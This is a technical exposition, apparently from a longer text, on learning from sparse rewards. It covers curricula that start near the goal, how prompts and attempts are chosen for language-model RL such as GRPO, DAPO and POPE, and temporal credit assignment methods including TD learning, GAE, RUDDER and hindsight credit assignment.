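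Wang and colleagues tested whether deeper networks explored better or learned more from the same experience. They had one network collect experience and trained both a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Extra depth therefore helped with both exploration and learning, but could not make up for experience that missed the important states. In preliminary tests on fixed collections of experience, greater depth helped little.

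Later papers qualify the case for deeper networks. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that added depth did not consistently help goal-reaching methods that lacked contrastive training, although its own method gave competitive results with 32 layers. *ANCRe* (2026) found that the usual connections between layers left much of the added depth unused.

*Arrive and Survive* (2026) reports that agents with very deep networks often reached the goal but could not stay there safely. With an added one-bit signal that marked failures, 8-layer networks matched or beat the earlier 64-layer ones on every task in the paper's comparison of depths.

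### Starting near the goal

If nine of the lock's switches are already right, a random choice for the tenth opens it half the time. Once the agent has learned that switch, the training program can start the agent with only eight right. The agent then has to guess the ninth switch but already knows the tenth, so it again succeeds half the time. The program keeps reducing the number of switches already set until the agent sets all ten itself.

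Each stage takes two episodes on average to produce a success, so all ten stages take an average of 20 episodes instead of 1,024. With twenty switches, the average is 40 instead of about a million. The number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of switches because the agent never has to guess more than one at once. Because the agent succeeds half the time, each reward also provides a full bit of information. A learner with perfect memory would know the whole ten-switch code after ten episodes, since a failure also reveals the right setting.

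These figures assume that the agent masters each stage before the next one begins. If it sets each of nine learned switches correctly 95% of the time, its success rate in the last stage is 32% instead of 50%. Moving the starting point back too quickly lowers the rate further, to 1 in 32 if the agent has to guess five unknown switches at once.

The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces this idea to early work by Asada and colleagues on learning from "easy missions". *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa and colleagues, 2017) automated it for robot control. The program starts in a state where the robot has reached the goal and takes random actions to find nearby states. The agent practises from these states, and the program estimates its return from each one. The program keeps the states from which the agent succeeds only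 some of the time, then takes more random actions from them to find harder starting points. Methods for selecting language model tasks also target this middle range of difficulty.

To make up for the missing reward, the method needs a known goal state and the ability to start episodes from chosen states. In many robot tasks, these reveal much less than the solution. For example, a picture of a peg in a hole does not show which motor commands put it there. On the lock, however, the goal state is the code, so anyone who can start an episode next to the goal could give the agent the code directly.

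Random actions from the goal must also lead to states from which the agent can return to it. If they break a part, for example, the agent cannot practise returning. On a physical robot, someone may have to put the arm and the object into every starting position by hand.

A recorded success can supply the starting points instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) describes the backward algorithm, in which the agent first practises from the last step of a demonstration and then from one step earlier each time. Go-Explore uses this algorithm to turn its recorded routes into reliable policies. The demonstration does not have to be very good. In Montezuma's Revenge, the routes from Go-Explore's search scored 24,758 on average, while the policies trained from them scored 43,791. Each policy learned from ten searches and could follow the best route among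 them.

Even one state from a demonstration can be enough for an agent to find a first success. To teach a robot arm to lift a box, Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half of the training episodes from that state. They later found that the recording was unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. Targets on the table gave the agent easier successes to learn from before it could lift anything.

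## Choosing tasks and attempts for language models that rarely succeed

A random policy has the same small chance of opening the ten-switch lock in every episode, but a pretrained language model's initial pass rate varies widely between problems. In a large collection of maths problems, the model may solve some nearly always, some occasionally, and some not once in hundreds of attempts. Developers have to decide how to divide attempts among these problems and what to do about the ones the model never solves.

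### Why learning is fastest at middling pass rates

Suppose a policy's pass rate on one task depends on a single adjustable score z, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Raising z slightly raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. A plain policy gradient, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, moves z in proportion to that same slope. With a learning rate η, one average update therefore improves the pass rate by about

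Δp ≈ η p²(1 − p)²

A model improves fastest on tasks it passes 50% of the time. The improvement is about 8 times smaller at a pass rate of 10%, and about 640 times smaller at 1%. GRPO narrows the gap by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, but with groups of eight attempts, the model still improves about 450 times more slowly on a task at 1% than on one at 50%.

Most of the training time therefore goes on the early stages. With the plain gradient, raising the success rate from 1% to 10% takes about seven times as many updates as raising it from 10% to 50%. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% takes nearly ten times as many updates as raising it from 1% to 10%.

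*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the benefit of an update as p(1 − p)² instead, which peaks at a pass rate of 1/3. In the one-score policy, the increase in p from a single successful answer is proportional to the same expression, because the answer raises z in proportion to 1 − p, and p then rises by p(1 − p) times that amount. The two formulas peak at different pass rates, but both are zero at pass rates of 0 and 1.

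Both also treat each task as if the model learned it separately from the others. A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so practice on one problem can raise the pass rate on another. Some methods for unsolved problems depend on this transfer.

### Dropping prompts whose attempts all agree

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,917 maths problems to see how often GRPO groups produce no gradient. Each update used 256 prompts, with eight answers to each. Early in training, the share of prompts for which all eight answers were wrong reached nearly 95%. The share of answers that contributed to an update never rose above 60%, and it had fallen to about 20% by the thousandth update, partly because the model now got all eight answers right on many problems.

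DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, deals with these groups by dynamic sampling:

1. Draw prompts at random and sample a group of answers to each.
2. Mark the answers, and discard every group whose marks all agree.
3. Repeat with new prompts until the batch holds the planned number of mixed groups.
4. Update the policy on that batch.

If one group in five is mixed, filling a batch with 256 mixed groups takes 1,280 groups on average, or 10,240 answers instead of 2,048. The extra answers make each update less noisy but do not change its average direction, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing anyway. Training therefore does not shift towards hard problems, and a prompt with a pass rate of 1% still produces a mixed group in only about 8% of its turns. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* describes the use of a related technique, active sampling, in the code training of the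 open language model Olmo 3.

Online difficulty filtering goes further and keeps only prompts whose recent pass rate is within a chosen range, such as 20% to 80%. The program updates its estimates as the model improves, so a prompt can enter or leave the range. Unlike dynamic sampling, this changes the training objective, because it also removes prompts that would have produced a gradient. A group with one success in eight falls outside that range, even though it may contain the model's first correct answer to a hard problem. The estimates are also rough. A model with a 10% chance of solving a prompt will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, so permanently dropping prompts after eight failures can exclude some that the model is able to solve.

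Li and colleagues object to filtering for a similar reason. Late in their run, the model still failed every attempt at about a fifth of the prompts, and filtering would have removed these problems, where it had the most left to learn.

### Giving some problems more attempts

At a pass rate p, the average number of attempts needed to see both a success and a failure is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

This is 3 at a pass rate of 50% and 100 at 1%. For a 90% chance of a mixed group at 1%, the program needs 229 attempts. Giving every prompt that many would be far too expensive, so Li and colleagues keep the total fixed and divide it unequally. They treat the choice as a knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. The value of giving N attempts to a prompt is the chance of a mixed group multiplied by the benefit of an update:

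value = (1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ) × p(1 − p)²

The program takes p from the prompt's previous turn and searches for the division of attempts with the highest total value, usually in one or two seconds.

This rule gives the most attempts to prompts that are hard, but not the hardest. Suppose an extra attempt has to add at least 0.001 to the total value. A prompt with a pass rate of 50% then gets 7 attempts, one at 10% gets 20, and one at 5% gets 16. A prompt at 2% gets only the minimum of two, because even a mixed group would raise its pass rate very little. As the model learns to solve more prompts, attempts become available for harder ones, and in the experiments some prompts received as many as 93. Prompts with no recorded success have an estimated value of zero, so Li and colleagues give them any leftover attempts.

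Li and colleagues compared this method with ordinary GRPO on four models, using the same number of attempts. For three of them, the average score on six benchmarks was 1.9 to 3.8 points higher with the new method. They report a gain of 2.7 points for the fourth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but its scores on the individual benchmarks imply a gain of only about half a point. They call the method a free lunch because it uses no extra attempts. However, the amount of computation is only approximately equal, since attempts differ in length and answers to hard problems may well be longer.

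The method helped less with the hardest problems. After 1,000 updates of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO left 3,793 training problems unsolved and the knapsack method left 3,596, about 5% fewer. The model had solved 577 of those 3,596 at least once during training and then failed them again. Li and colleagues suggest storing these successful attempts and training on them more than once.

Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, proposes Never Give Up, a method that keeps attempting unsolved problems. This persistence could matter because, at a pass rate of 0.1%, a first success takes 1,000 attempts on average. With eight attempts per pass through the training set, that is about 125 passes. In the setup that Li and colleagues used, 125 passes would take nearly 8,800 updates, almost nine times the length of their run. Concentrating attempts on that problem would produce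 the success much earlier.

Retrying a problem until the model solves it uses the most compute on problems that the model cannot solve at all. No number of failures proves that the next attempt will fail too, so any such method needs a limit on attempts per problem. One success in 1,000 attempts gives the policy only one successful example, and it may need several more before it succeeds often enough for ordinary training to work.

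### Making unsolved problems easier

More attempts help little if the pass rate is practically zero. According to *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model can fail to solve some problems even in hundreds of attempts.

*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) gives examples from models that read images. A 3-billion-parameter model correctly ordered the pieces of a jigsaw in 0.21% of cases and read the time from a clock in 0.03%. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per prompt taught it neither task. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 6.09% on the jigsaws and did improve. With 32 prompts per update, these pass rates average about 0.5, 0.08 and 16 successes per update, respectively.

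One remedy is to give the model the beginning of a known solution. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.03% of attempts. Given the first three steps, it succeeds in 4% of attempts, and given the first four, in 20%. Starting a robot near its goal makes success more likely in the same way.

The model learns only from the part it writes itself, so a prefix of four correct steps lets it practise the fifth, which it would otherwise reach only 0.16% of the time. The training program can shorten the prefix as the model improves, or mix attempts with and without the prefix and rely on the model to apply what it learns to the earlier steps. If the prefix is too long, every attempt succeeds and the group again produces no gradient.

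Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) uses partial solutions in this way. According to *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, it beat ordinary GRPO on two sets of competition problems from 2025:

| Test | GRPO, one attempt | POPE, one attempt | GRPO, 16 attempts | POPE, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 49.6% | 53.1% | 81.4% | 82.6% |
| HMMT | 31.0% | 37.8% | 63.8% | 67.5% |

The gains are larger with one attempt than with 16, so a large part of the benefit came from solving problems more reliably. POPE also needs a written solution for every hard problem, which can be expensive to get.

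A reader's notes on the method, *POPE Learning to Reason on Hard Problems via Privileged On Policy Exploration*, report that two changes the researchers tried were not enough to get learning started on those hard problems without partial solutions. One was a bonus for less predictable wording, and the other was a looser limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability. Such a bonus makes the answers more varied, but most of the new variants are also wrong.

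A model can also use a reference after it has failed. In *ReDraft*, the 3-billion-parameter model used a reference to revise its wrong answers, and the verifier accepted 92% of the revised jigsaw answers and 57% of the revised clock readings. The accepted revisions could then serve as training examples. These percentages overstate the model's ability, because revising an answer with a reference is much easier than answering without one.

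Another option is to rewrite the problem in an easier form, as the method Cog-DRIFT does. For instance, turning an open question into a multiple-choice question with four options raises the pass rate to at least 25% for a model that guesses. About 90% of groups of eight attempts will then contain both right and wrong answers. But many of the rewarded answers will be lucky guesses, and the easier form helps only if the model can apply what it learns to the open question.

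The same tools can make solved problems useful again. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, most groups of eight attempts contain no failure. The program can save one of the rare failed answers, cut it off partway, and have the model continue from there. If the model recovers half the time, nearly every group contains both successes and failures, and the model practises noticing and correcting mistakes. The pass rate on that problem can rise by only one percentage point, so the method is worthwhile only if learning to recover from mistakes also helps on problems that the model fails more often.

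### An experiment with no rewards at all

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several remedies on a task where the model never succeeded. The prompt describes a star-shaped network of points with ten branches from the centre, each with a path length of ten. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the end of one named branch, and it gets a reward of 1 for the correct path and 0 for anything else.

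The task is much less like the lock than it first appears. A model that chose a branch at random and copied it out correctly would succeed one time in ten. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model in the experiment, never succeeded, so it must have been making mistakes in following branches as well as in choosing them. It could practise both skills on smaller stars.

Prakash and Buvanesh trained the model with four methods, none of which produced a success. Each method ran for up to 1,000 updates or 24 hours, except the two slower ones, which were allowed about five times as long.

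Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, had nothing to learn from, as expected. VinePPO estimates how much each step of an answer helped. It makes three attempts to finish the answer from before the step and three from after it, and credits the step with the difference in average reward. Since all of these attempts failed, every difference was zero. Rewards for intermediate steps are no less sparse than the final reward if they are calculated from the same final successes.

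Rewarding Progress makes the same comparison but lets another model, called a prover, finish the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could solve the task about 65% and 85% of the time, and roughly half of the steps received some credit. The model still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model. A prover may recover easily from a step that leaves the weaker model stuck, so a step that helps the prover may not help the model.

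The fourth method, Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage variety. When nearly every attempt fails, the method gives the failures very large negative weights. The model learned to avoid what it had written without learning what to write instead, and it too began to repeat characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the repetition, but the pass rate stayed at zero.

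All four methods worked on a star with three branches and a path length of three, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. A simple programming error is therefore an unlikely explanation, although Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods.

Changing the training problems did work. They mixed the large stars in equal numbers with smaller ones and used plain Dr. GRPO:

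| Smaller stars in the mixture | Did the model learn the large star? |
|---|---|
| 5 branches, path length 5 | yes |
| 2 branches, path length 5 | no |
| 5 branches, path length 2 | no |
| All three kinds | yes |

With two branches, the model learned to check two and then answer, which is usually not enough when there are ten. With a path length of two, it could look up the answer in the list of connections and never had to follow a branch and turn back. In both cases, the average reward stopped at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. On the stars with five branches and a path length of five, the model had to search several branches and follow each to the end.

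Prakash and Buvanesh had trained one of the provers only on stars with five branches and a path length of five, yet it solved about 65% of the large ones. Training on the large stars as well raised that to about 85%, so most of the improvement came before the prover had received any reward on the large stars.

Prakash and Buvanesh advise including problems of every available difficulty, since it is hard to know in advance which ones teach a useful skill. Their experiment supports this only in part. The mixture of all three smaller kinds of problem included the one that already worked alone, so the result shows that the unhelpful problems did no serious harm, but not that a broad mixture will usually contain a helpful kind. The study also used one small model and one artificial task, in which the easy and hard problems call for the same procedure. They note that Sun, Cao and colleagues used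 a similar strategy to get past zero rewards in programming. Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can discover something new, but only with careful training.

### Whether hard problems improve in ordinary training

Noukhovitch tracked Olmo 3.1's performance on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME while it trained on other mathematics. He called a problem hard if the original model failed all 32 attempts, and divided the rest into a medium group, with an average pass rate of 3.8%, and an easy group, with 22.7%. The model improved dramatically on the easy problems, but by the end of training it still failed all 32 attempts at most of the hard ones. He calls this the Matthew Effect, in which those who already have the most gain the most.

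The pattern alone does not show that training neglects hard problems. If training multiplied the odds of success on every problem by nine, a pass rate of 22.7% would rise to about 73%, one of 3.8% to 26%, and one of 0.1% to only 0.9%. There would still be about a 75% chance that 32 attempts at the last problem would all fail.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that pretraining itself holds the model back. They pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the right digit. In the main experiment, the most common digit in the pretraining data appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. GRPO training on common digits reduced pass@k. Training on rare digits raised it at first, but then the network began to forget the common ones and pass@k fell. A network that started from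 random weights showed no such decline.

When pretraining was more uneven, the network took longer to learn the rare digits, and fewer parameters changed. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the network mostly reuses the features it already has, which suit the common digits. In their tests on language models, a linear approximation around the original parameters often described the trained model well, as one would expect if its internal features had barely changed.

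The digit experiment cannot fully distinguish this explanation from a simpler one. A network that has rarely seen a digit also rarely guesses it, so it earns a reward for that digit less often. That would delay learning even if the features were perfectly flexible.

Nguyen and colleagues found that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems brought modest gains overall but did the most to extend what the model could solve, and long training on them made it forget easier ones. The result for hard problems fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that updating only on problems with eight failures raised pass@256. The forgetting suggests that developers should keep some easy problems in the training set even after the model has learned them.

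*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports a more favourable result for training on hard problems. The model practised turning descriptions of planning problems into mathematical form, and training worked best when half of the problems were hard, 30% medium and 20% easy. Giving priority to easy problems lowered its scores most on the difficult benchmarks. The program regularly updated its difficulty labels, so problems did not stay labelled "hard" after the model had learned them. The hard problems may also have included some that the model sometimes solved, and favouring those is compatible with the slow learning that the formulas predict when the success rate is near zero.

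### How many failures make a problem unsolvable

Difficulty labels depend on the number of attempts. If all N attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the pass rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

| Failures without a success | Highest plausible pass rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

The model failed all 32 attempts at each of Noukhovitch's hard problems, but some may have been no harder than the medium ones. At the medium group's average pass rate of 3.8%, the model would fail 32 times in a row 29% of the time. The starting model failed all 128 attempts at each problem used for POPE, and the reader's notes call these problems "provably unsolvable" for it. At a pass rate of 1%, it would still fail 128 times in a row more than a quarter of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studies how reliable labels like "hard" and "unsolvable" are.

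*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) checked some of these labels by making more attempts. It compared an image generator before and after reinforcement learning on 398 prompts, with up to 128 attempts at each. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the original model did not. The original model solved 10 of those 20 when it had 1,024 attempts. Most of the other 10 prompts described an unusual combination of colours and positions, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. The original model may have been able to solve some of those 10 too, because people checked only the images that automatic judges had accepted, and the judges sometimes rejected correct ones.

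Choosing problems because a model has solved them causes the opposite error. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that a base model and its trained version had both failed 16 times, but that a third system had solved at least once. The third system's pass rate on these problems was 9.4% in the original 16 attempts and 3.6% in a new test with 256 attempts. The first figure was too high because lucky successes had affected which problems were selected. A developer who selects newly solved problems will likewise overestimate how much the model has improved on them, so the estimate should come from new attempts.

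The limit on answer length also matters. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), between about a tenth and a third of the gain from reinforcement learning came from problems that the base model had never solved but on which it had left some answers unfinished. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the base models solved some, but fewer than half, of the problems in this group that the trained models had solved. In 56 of 57 cases where a single step decided the result, the base model had written that step in one of its own attempts.

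## Assigning credit to early actions for a later reward

Once some attempts succeed and others fail, the agent has to work out which actions made the difference. On the ten-switch lock this is easy, because every switch has to be right. If only the first switch works and the other nine are dummies, a random policy opens the lock half the time, so the reward is no longer sparse. But the reward does not indicate which switch opened the lock.

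Pignatelli and colleagues define the problem with a function K(c, a, g). It takes a context c, an action a and a goal g, and gives the action's influence on the goal as a number. The context is usually the current state, but it can include later events. Temporal credit assignment means using a finite collection of episodes to find parameters φ for which a learned function K̃ matches K:

K̃(c, a, g, φ) = K(c, a, g) for every context, action and goal

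The definition does not specify which measure of influence to use. Most methods use the expected return Q(s, a) or the advantage. These are fairly easy to learn, but they reflect only how actions and returns correlate under one policy. A measure of causal influence would be more robust to changes in the task, but it is much harder to learn from experience.

An agent can have an optimal policy without having learned which of its actions led to the reward. For example, suppose a lock has ten switches and only the first affects whether it opens. An agent that always sets the first switch correctly and the other nine to the left will open the lock every time, even though those nine settings contribute nothing.

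Credit assignment also differs from exploration, which has to produce the successes in the first place. If an agent's experience already includes enough successful episodes and it still does not improve, the cause is poor credit assignment. Pignatelli and colleagues call it an open question how many successes are enough. They cite studies in which agents improved greatly when they trained more often on their few successes, so exploration had already produced enough of them. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing each weight's effect on a network's output, addresses a third problem, which is deciding which weights to change.

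### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning

There are two basic ways to learn the value of an early state. Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode ends and moves the estimate for each state towards the return that followed it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves each estimate towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next state:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

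The difference δₜ is the TD error, and α is the learning rate. For example, an agent can only walk forward through a corridor of ten states and receives a reward of 1 at the end. All estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting.

| After episode | TD, state 8 | TD, state 9 | TD, state 10 | Monte Carlo, every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
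| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.938 |

With TD learning, the reward's effect spreads back one state per episode. The estimate for the first state stays at 0 until the tenth episode, when it rises to 0.001. By then, Monte Carlo learning has raised the same estimate to 0.999.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) states that the number of TD updates needed to correct an estimate grows exponentially with the delay. In the corridor, whether this happens depends on the learning rate. At a fixed rate of 0.5, the first state's estimate reaches 0.5 after 19 episodes with ten states and after 39 with twenty. But if each estimate is the plain average of all its past targets, the early zeros keep it low. The first of ten states then needs almost 9,000 episodes to reach 0.5, and each additional state multiplies that number by about 2.7.

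With one-step updates, information about a reward moves back only one state per episode if the program keeps a separate estimate for each state and updates the estimates in the order it visited the states. If the program stores the episode and updates the last state first, some of the reward reaches the first state in a single pass. A neural network can also spread a change to similar states, including states whose estimates should not change.

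TD learning has an advantage when returns are noisy. Suppose the agent chooses between two doors, one of which gives an immediate reward of 1. Both lead to the same corridor, where 100 coin tosses each add or subtract 1. The tosses give the return a standard deviation of 10. Monte Carlo learning needs 800 tries of each door to measure the difference of 1 between them with a standard error of 0.5. TD learning adds the same corridor estimate to both doors, so the noise largely cancels and the difference becomes clear after a few tries.

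TD learning loses this advantage if the better door instead gives the agent a key that earns a reward of 1 at the end of the corridor. Being in the corridor with the key is a different state from being there without it, so a table needs a separate value estimate for each, with its own noise. TD learning then needs about as many episodes as Monte Carlo learning.

TD estimates can also be biased because they rely on other estimates that may be wrong. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) points out that this bias can be permanent when the agent cannot see the full state. If the agent could not see whether it had the key, the corridor would have the same estimate with or without it, and the agent would never learn through one-step TD that the key was worth picking up.

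In a policy gradient, Monte Carlo credit is unbiased, but it also goes to actions that had no effect on the reward. Suppose an agent sets ten switches in each episode, and only one affects the reward while the other nine are dummies. With a baseline of 1/2, a success gives all ten choices an advantage of +1/2, and a failure gives them −1/2. The updates to the working switch always favour the right setting, so after 100 episodes of a fixed random policy they add up to 50. The updates to each dummy go either way at random and typically add up to about 5. With 10,000 dummies, their combined drift is at least as large as the progress on the working switch until about 10,000 episodes have passed. This drift would be harmless if it affected only the dummies, but in a neural network it changes weights that other actions use.

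An accurate value function removes this noise. The value is 1/2 at the start and becomes 1 or 0 as soon as the agent sets the first switch. The TD error is therefore +1/2 or −1/2 for the first switch and 0 for every dummy. Lambert notes that for language models the TD error equals the advantage, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same next state. The equality holds only if the value function is accurate, and such a function is hard to learn when rewards are late and rare.

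### Methods between the two

An n-step return uses n real rewards before it turns to an estimate:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

The n-step return is the TD target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo return when n is large enough to reach the end of the episode. With n = 5, credit for the reward moves back five states per episode, so it reaches the start of the ten-state corridor in the second episode.

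The λ-return averages over all these lengths, giving the n-step return a weight proportional to λⁿ⁻¹, where λ is between 0 and 1. Eligibility traces achieve nearly the same effect without waiting for the end of the episode. The program keeps a number called a trace for each state. At each step, it multiplies every trace by γλ and then adds 1 to the trace of the current state. Each TD error changes every state's estimate in proportion to its trace. In a variant called replacing traces, repeated visits cannot push a trace above a fixed cap.

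After one episode in the corridor, the estimates are:

| Method | State 1 | State 5 | State 9 | State 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Five-step return | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Traces with λ = 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Policy gradient methods use the same idea to estimate advantages. Generalized advantage estimation, the subject of *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up the TD errors from the current step onwards with shrinking weights:

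Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the sum includes only the current TD error. With λ = 1, it equals the return minus the estimated value of the current state, so errors in later value estimates cancel out, but the sum includes all the noise in the later rewards.

On the lock with nine dummies, the choice of λ doesn't matter if the value function is accurate, because only the first switch has a nonzero TD error. If the value function is untrained and gives 1/2 everywhere, a success produces only one nonzero TD error, which is 1/2 at the tenth switch. With λ = 0.95 and no discounting, the tenth switch, a dummy, then gets an advantage of 0.5, while the first switch, which opened the lock, gets 0.32. If 1,000 dummies followed the working switch, its advantage would be practically zero.

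Until the value function is accurate, all these methods treat recent actions as more important. Pignatelli and colleagues note that this assumption is especially poor early in training, when an exploring agent may pick up a key and wander for hundreds of steps before reaching the door. One alternative is to assign credit to longer units of behaviour, called options, such as "fetch the key". If each option lasts 100 steps, an episode of 1,000 steps becomes a chain of ten decisions. The agent must then learn useful options and when to use them.

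### What discounting does to distant rewards

Discounting shrinks distant rewards even when the value function is perfect. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in games and robotics, a reward's discounted value halves with every 69 steps of delay.

| Discount factor | Value of a reward of 1 after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
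| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent with γ = 0.99 should prefer a reward of 1 now to a reward of 20,000 after 1,000 steps. If the designer wants the larger reward, better credit assignment will not help, because the agent's discounted objective favours the smaller one.

Raising γ removes that distortion but adds more noise from later events to the return. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) shows both effects. In the game of Catch, the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball. A standard agent did well with γ = 0.9 when it received a point immediately after each catch, but it did best with γ = 0.99 when it received the points only at the end of the episode. In another of the paper's tasks, unrelated rewards come between the important action and its result, and a high γ generally doesn't help because it includes those rewards in the return.

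### RUDDER

RUDDER tries to remove the delay by paying out the reward earlier. It trains a recurrent network, which reads an episode step by step and keeps a memory, to predict the final return from what has happened so far. If gₜ is the prediction after step t, the new reward for that step is the change in the prediction:

Rₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

The prediction before the first step counts as 0. On the lock with nine dummies, a well-trained network predicts 1 or 0 as soon as the agent sets the first switch. The agent therefore gets 1 for setting that switch correctly and 0 for everything else.

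The changes in prediction add up to the last prediction, and the program adds any remaining error as a reward at the end of the episode. Each episode therefore keeps its original total reward, so the best policy stays the same even if the predictions are poor. If the predictions are perfect, the expected future reward after every step is zero, and the agent can learn an action's value by averaging its immediate reward. Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy, but it keeps the delayed reward and adds others to it.

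A network can predict the return without identifying what caused it. In the last room of a maze, for instance, it can base its prediction on the open treasure chest and ignore the key that the agent picked up earlier. To discourage this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave the network the differences between successive states, so that it had to store important changes when they happened.

RUDDER was first tested on three small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, an agent that starts by moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately but gains 150 at the end, 18 steps later. Any other opening earns 50 points and nothing more. The moves in between don't affect the return. On all three tasks, RUDDER learned significantly faster than every method it was compared with.

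The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. Adding RUDDER to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient method, sped up learning on 32 games and raised the final score on 29. If RUDDER made no difference, PPO with RUDDER would still score higher on at least 29 games about a quarter of the time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report considerable gains on four games with long delays, where the method should help. They also acknowledge that the network takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can produce misleading rewards. On Atari, they limited it to stretches of 500 frames.

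Later methods still divided up the return, but in simpler ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several. One learns a reward for each step by minimising the squared difference between the sum of these rewards and the episode's return. Another gives every step an equal share, which works because good actions appear more often in episodes with high returns. A third fits the return using a random selection of steps, so long episodes take less computation.

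### Hindsight credit assignment

Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome. Harutyunyan and colleagues ask how likely it is that the agent took action a in state s, given that the episode later produced return z. If this probability, h(a | s, z), is the same as the policy's ordinary probability π(a | s), the outcome says nothing about the action, and the action gets no credit. The credit for one episode is

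(1 − π(a | s)/h(a | s, z)) × z

On the lock with nine dummies, all successful episodes have the first switch right, so h = 1. Since π = 1/2, the credit is 1/2. The dummies point left in half of the successes and half of the failures, so their credit is 0.

On the original lock, each of the ten switches gets a credit of 1/2 after a success. If the first switch is right, the episode succeeds with probability 1/512, so the average credit for that switch is 1/1,024, which equals its advantage. But the formula does not give the correct negative advantage for a wrong switch, because it requires that every action can occur with every possible return, and a wrong switch never occurs with a return of 1.

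A second version conditions on a later state instead of the return. By Bayes' rule, the ratio h/π equals the probability of reaching that state after action a, divided by the probability of reaching it when the policy chooses the action. The program multiplies each later reward by this ratio. The agent can then learn from a single episode about actions it did not take, if they would have made the same state more or less likely.

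Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary policy gradient on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs. In one, the first choice determines a final reward or penalty, but all the states in between look alike. A three-step return failed because it relied on the values of those states. Monte Carlo returns worked, but less well as random rewards were added along the way. The version that conditions on states performed best under this noise, while the version that conditions on returns did no better than the baseline because it had to learn the distribution of the noise. In another task, where the important state was hidden, only the version that conditions on returns helped.

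The results depend on a good estimate of h. If the policy takes an action half the time but the network wrongly estimates h at 0.01, the credit for a return of 1 becomes −49. Harutyunyan and colleagues left using the method with large neural networks to future research. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) listed learning h from limited data and adding a value baseline as open questions. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) noted that h is usually unknown, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) addressed the difficulty of estimating the ratio in practice.

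Another successor, counterfactual credit assignment, conditions on features of the future that the action could not have affected, such as the weather. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, this helps separate the effect of the action from luck.

### Synthetic returns

Raposo and colleagues look for earlier states that help to predict a later reward. Their network fits the reward at each step as

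rₜ ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) × [c(s₀) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)]

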